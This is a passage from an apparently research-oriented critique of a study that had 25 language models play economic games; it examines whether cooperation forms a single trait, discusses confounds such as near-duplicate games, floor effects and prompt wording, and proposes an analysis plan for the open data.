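The reciprocity table also allows a small test of whether cooperation is one trait. Affonso reports how often each of the 25 models cooperated after the opponent cooperated, and how often after the opponent defected. If cooperativeness meant cooperating whatever the other player does, models with a high rate in one case should tend to have a high rate in the other.

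Across the models, the rates of cooperation after cooperation and after defection correlate at −0.18, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.24 if the models are independent. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B strongly affects this result because it cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Without it, the correlation is −0.03.

Models' overall cooperation rate correlates at 0.96 with their cooperation rate after the other player cooperates and at −0.08 with their rate after the other player defects. In this dataset, the overall rate therefore reflects almost entirely how often a model returns cooperation. A factor based on these rates might be better called reciprocity.

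The result does not rule out a weaker trait of unconditional kindness. Twenty of the 25 models cooperated less than 10% of the time after a defection, so there was little room for them to differ. Such a trait could also show in the last round, when a player can defect without being punished. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round 9 to 0% in round 10, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47% to 1.5%. An average over ten rounds hides this difference, which may matter more to a user than the average does.

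### Trust and bargaining

Affonso reports that trust shows a pattern parallel to cooperation, ranging from an index of 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Apart from these two extremes, the tables give trust only as developer averages. Across the seven developers in the table above, average trust and cooperation correlate at only about 0.1. Excluding Meta, whose one model has the highest trust index in the table and the lowest cooperation rate, raises the correlation to about 0.8. Seven averages are far too few to choose between the two figures, since a single developer can change the correlation this much.

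The claim about bargaining is weaker. Affonso calls cooperation and aggressive negotiation "orthogonal dimensions of strategic personality", because models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total whatever their cooperation rate. But Affonso does not give the correlation between the two, and it could still be strong. Correlations are calculated from standardized scores, so demands could rise or fall closely with cooperation even within a narrow range.

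With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of zero would still be compatible with true values from -0.40 to 0.40. The demands come from games between models, which only 16 of the 25 played, and with 16 models the range widens to -0.50 to 0.50. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, the lower part of the range of demands, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. That points to a negative correlation, as one would expect if cooperative models also bargained more gently.

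### Near-identical games

The 38 games are variations on about 28 distinct games. Four of the ten cooperation games are prisoner's dilemmas that differ only in their payoffs, and three are public goods games that differ only in the return on contributions. Such variants can form a factor of their own. Suppose the four prisoner's dilemmas correlate at 0.9 with each other, and the other six games are unrelated to them and to one another. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, well above the cutoff of about 2.6 for ten games and 25 models. Parallel analysis would therefore retain a factor that reflects only the prisoner's dilemma.

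If all other pairs of games correlate at 0.3, there is a general factor, but the four prisoner's dilemma variants distort the first component. The variants correlate with it at 0.90 and the other six games at only 0.49, so it would largely measure behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. Averaging the variants into one score avoids this.

Affonso's "harsh" variant also rewards taking turns defecting more than steady cooperation. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0, so two players who take turns would average 3.5 points each, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. A pair that works this out is cooperating very well, but its cooperation rate is only 50%.

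Near-duplicates also cause trouble in regressions. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games and used the scores to predict how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports. In two of the games, players take tokens from a shared pool, and one of these games also lets players punish those who take too much. When the researchers regressed report quality on the game scores, taking more had a coefficient of +0.65 in the game without punishment and −0.52 in the game with it. They interpret the contrast as sensitivity to institutions, but two predictors that measure nearly the same thing often get large coefficients with opposite signs. The coefficients shrank to +0.42 and −0.26 when the researchers estimated the game scores separately from the outcomes.

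### Models near zero and models that favour large numbers

GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 1.5%, 6.3% and 8.3% of rounds. Three models with rates this low can make it look as if there is a general factor. Suppose they defect almost always in every game, while the other 22 models' scores are unrelated from one game to another. If scores in each game are as spread out as the overall rates, every pair of games will still correlate at about 0.39, which corresponds to loadings of 0.62. The three models may well share a real tendency to defect, but the factor would not describe differences among the other 22. An analyst should report the results with and without the three models.

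The problem gets worse if nearly every model scores at the floor. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight of nine models, all but GPT-4o, defected practically every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Those scores have almost no variance to analyse. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was. Six models moved from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. A version of the game that set similarity within that range would separate models much better than the standard one.

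Kumar and colleagues found that several small models chose numbers close to the maximum of 10 in most games. Choosing 10 is selfish when it means taking tokens from a shared pool, but fully cooperative when it means effort in a team game. In a third game, these models gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round when about 1 would have been a fair share. If the cooperative choice is always a large number, as in public goods and trust games, this habit of choosing large numbers could produce a common factor by itself. If the cooperative choice is large in some games and small in others, the habit could hide a real factor. A set of games should include both kinds so that the analyst can tell the habit from cooperativeness.

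### Labels, payoffs and wording

Cooperation scores also depend on how the prompt presents the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When the options were called Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated every time and Llama-3-8B cooperated 2% of the time. When the options were called Circle and Square and the task was worded neutrally, the larger models fell to between 36% and 52%, while Llama-3-8B rose to 72%. The least cooperative model became the most cooperative, although the results with neutral labels varied a good deal between runs.

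Affonso's random letters avoid a shared reaction to the word "cooperate", but a model could still recognize a famous game by its payoffs.

Changing the payoffs can also change how much models cooperate, even when the game stays strategically the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played 10,000 games in five languages. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the scales, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%. Six of the ten correlations between the models' response curves were negative, so changing the scale can change the models' ranking as well as their average cooperation rate. The researchers conclude that cooperation measures should not be treated as fixed traits.

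The danger is probably smaller in Affonso's data than these ranges suggest, because the largest shifts occurred with payoffs in small fractions and Affonso used whole numbers. But the stakes still range from a few points in the prisoner's dilemma to 100 tokens in the dictator game. Each model's reaction to the size of the numbers adds variance specific to a game and may make games with similar stakes correlate.

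In the same experiment, Qwen3 235B cooperated 68 percentage points more often when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, at payoffs near the usual scale and above. It may have misread which option was cooperative, since the game stated payoffs as penalties. If so, a column of such scores would partly measure how well the models understood the game.

Researchers can also confuse the direction. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes the payoffs of an earlier version of this game as rewards but gives the options labels that make sense only if the payoffs are penalties. Coding one game backwards changes the sign of its loading, which can make a real general factor appear to fail. The study also found that the prompt's language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

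Some changes of wording have little effect. When Kumar and colleagues reworded their prompts, scores moved by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (purely selfish play). *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to take a growing sum or pass it on. Behaviour differed more between models than between versions of the game or types of prompt. Models therefore differ in stable ways, at least within a game.

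### Evidence across games from other studies

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives weak evidence that such differences carry over from one game to another. It places models in high-stakes scenarios based on classic games. Both players cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and in 77% of games of Chicken, where mutual defection is catastrophic for both. Models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma showed some tendency to defect in Chicken too. A general factor would produce this pattern, but the result covers only one pair of games.

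*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds closer agreement. Preferences estimated from a model's choices in one game matched those estimated from another, sometimes better than they matched the model's instructions. However, the correlations are across personas, so they show that an instruction to be generous affects a model's choices in several games, but not that models differ in generosity without one.

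The 41 models tested by Kumar and colleagues could be used for a second test of a cooperative factor. Fifteen of them are Alibaba's Qwen models, so if they cluster as much as the models in Affonso's data, a correlation across all 41 would be about as precise as one across 29 independent models. Kumar and colleagues found no uniform bias towards prosocial behaviour. About 64% of results in the team-effort game were close to the best outcome for the group, compared with 0.5% in the shared-pool game without punishment. But these are differences in average level, which don't show whether the same models do relatively well in both games.

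### An analysis of the open data

Affonso's public files contain the choices, opponents and trial details needed for a proper test. A reasonable plan, fixed before looking at any correlations, would be:

1. Combine the standard and thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cooperation rates differ by 0.5 points, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which differ by 2. This leaves 23 rows.
2. Compute seven scores: the prisoner's dilemma (averaged over its variants, with the harsh one left out), public goods (averaged over three), the commons dilemma, the diner's dilemma, trust (averaged over two), gift exchange and the dictator game. Reverse the scores where a high number means selfishness. Leave out the El Farol bar game, where players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, because neither choice is clearly cooperative.
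3. Use only trials against scripted opponents that all the models faced, and give each script equal weight. Repeat the analysis with first-round choices, which cannot depend on how the opponent has played.
4. Estimate the reliability of each score separately for frontier and other models, by comparing results from different halves of the scripts.
5. Report all 21 correlations, and compare the first eigenvalue with those of random tables that have the same developer families.
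6. Test one factor against two groups named in advance, such as the four dilemmas and the three games about transferring money.
7. Repeat everything without Anthropic, without the three models near zero, and without Llama 3.3 70B.
8. Check discriminant validity by testing whether the factor scores predict auction bids, guesses and bargaining demands as well as they predict cooperation.

If clustering stays as estimated above, the 23 rows would give about as much information about a correlation as 19 independent models. The noise edge for seven games would then be about 2.6. The first eigenvalue would exceed that if the average correlation between games were above about 0.26. By de Winter's criterion, six games with loadings of 0.6 need 18 units, so 19 would be just enough, but they would be far too few if the loadings were 0.4.

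The cheapest improvement would be to run more trials for the nine frontier models. Bringing them up to five trials per combination in all 38 games would take about 15,700 more trials. This would cost less than $2,500 even if every trial cost about $0.15, the price for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the study.
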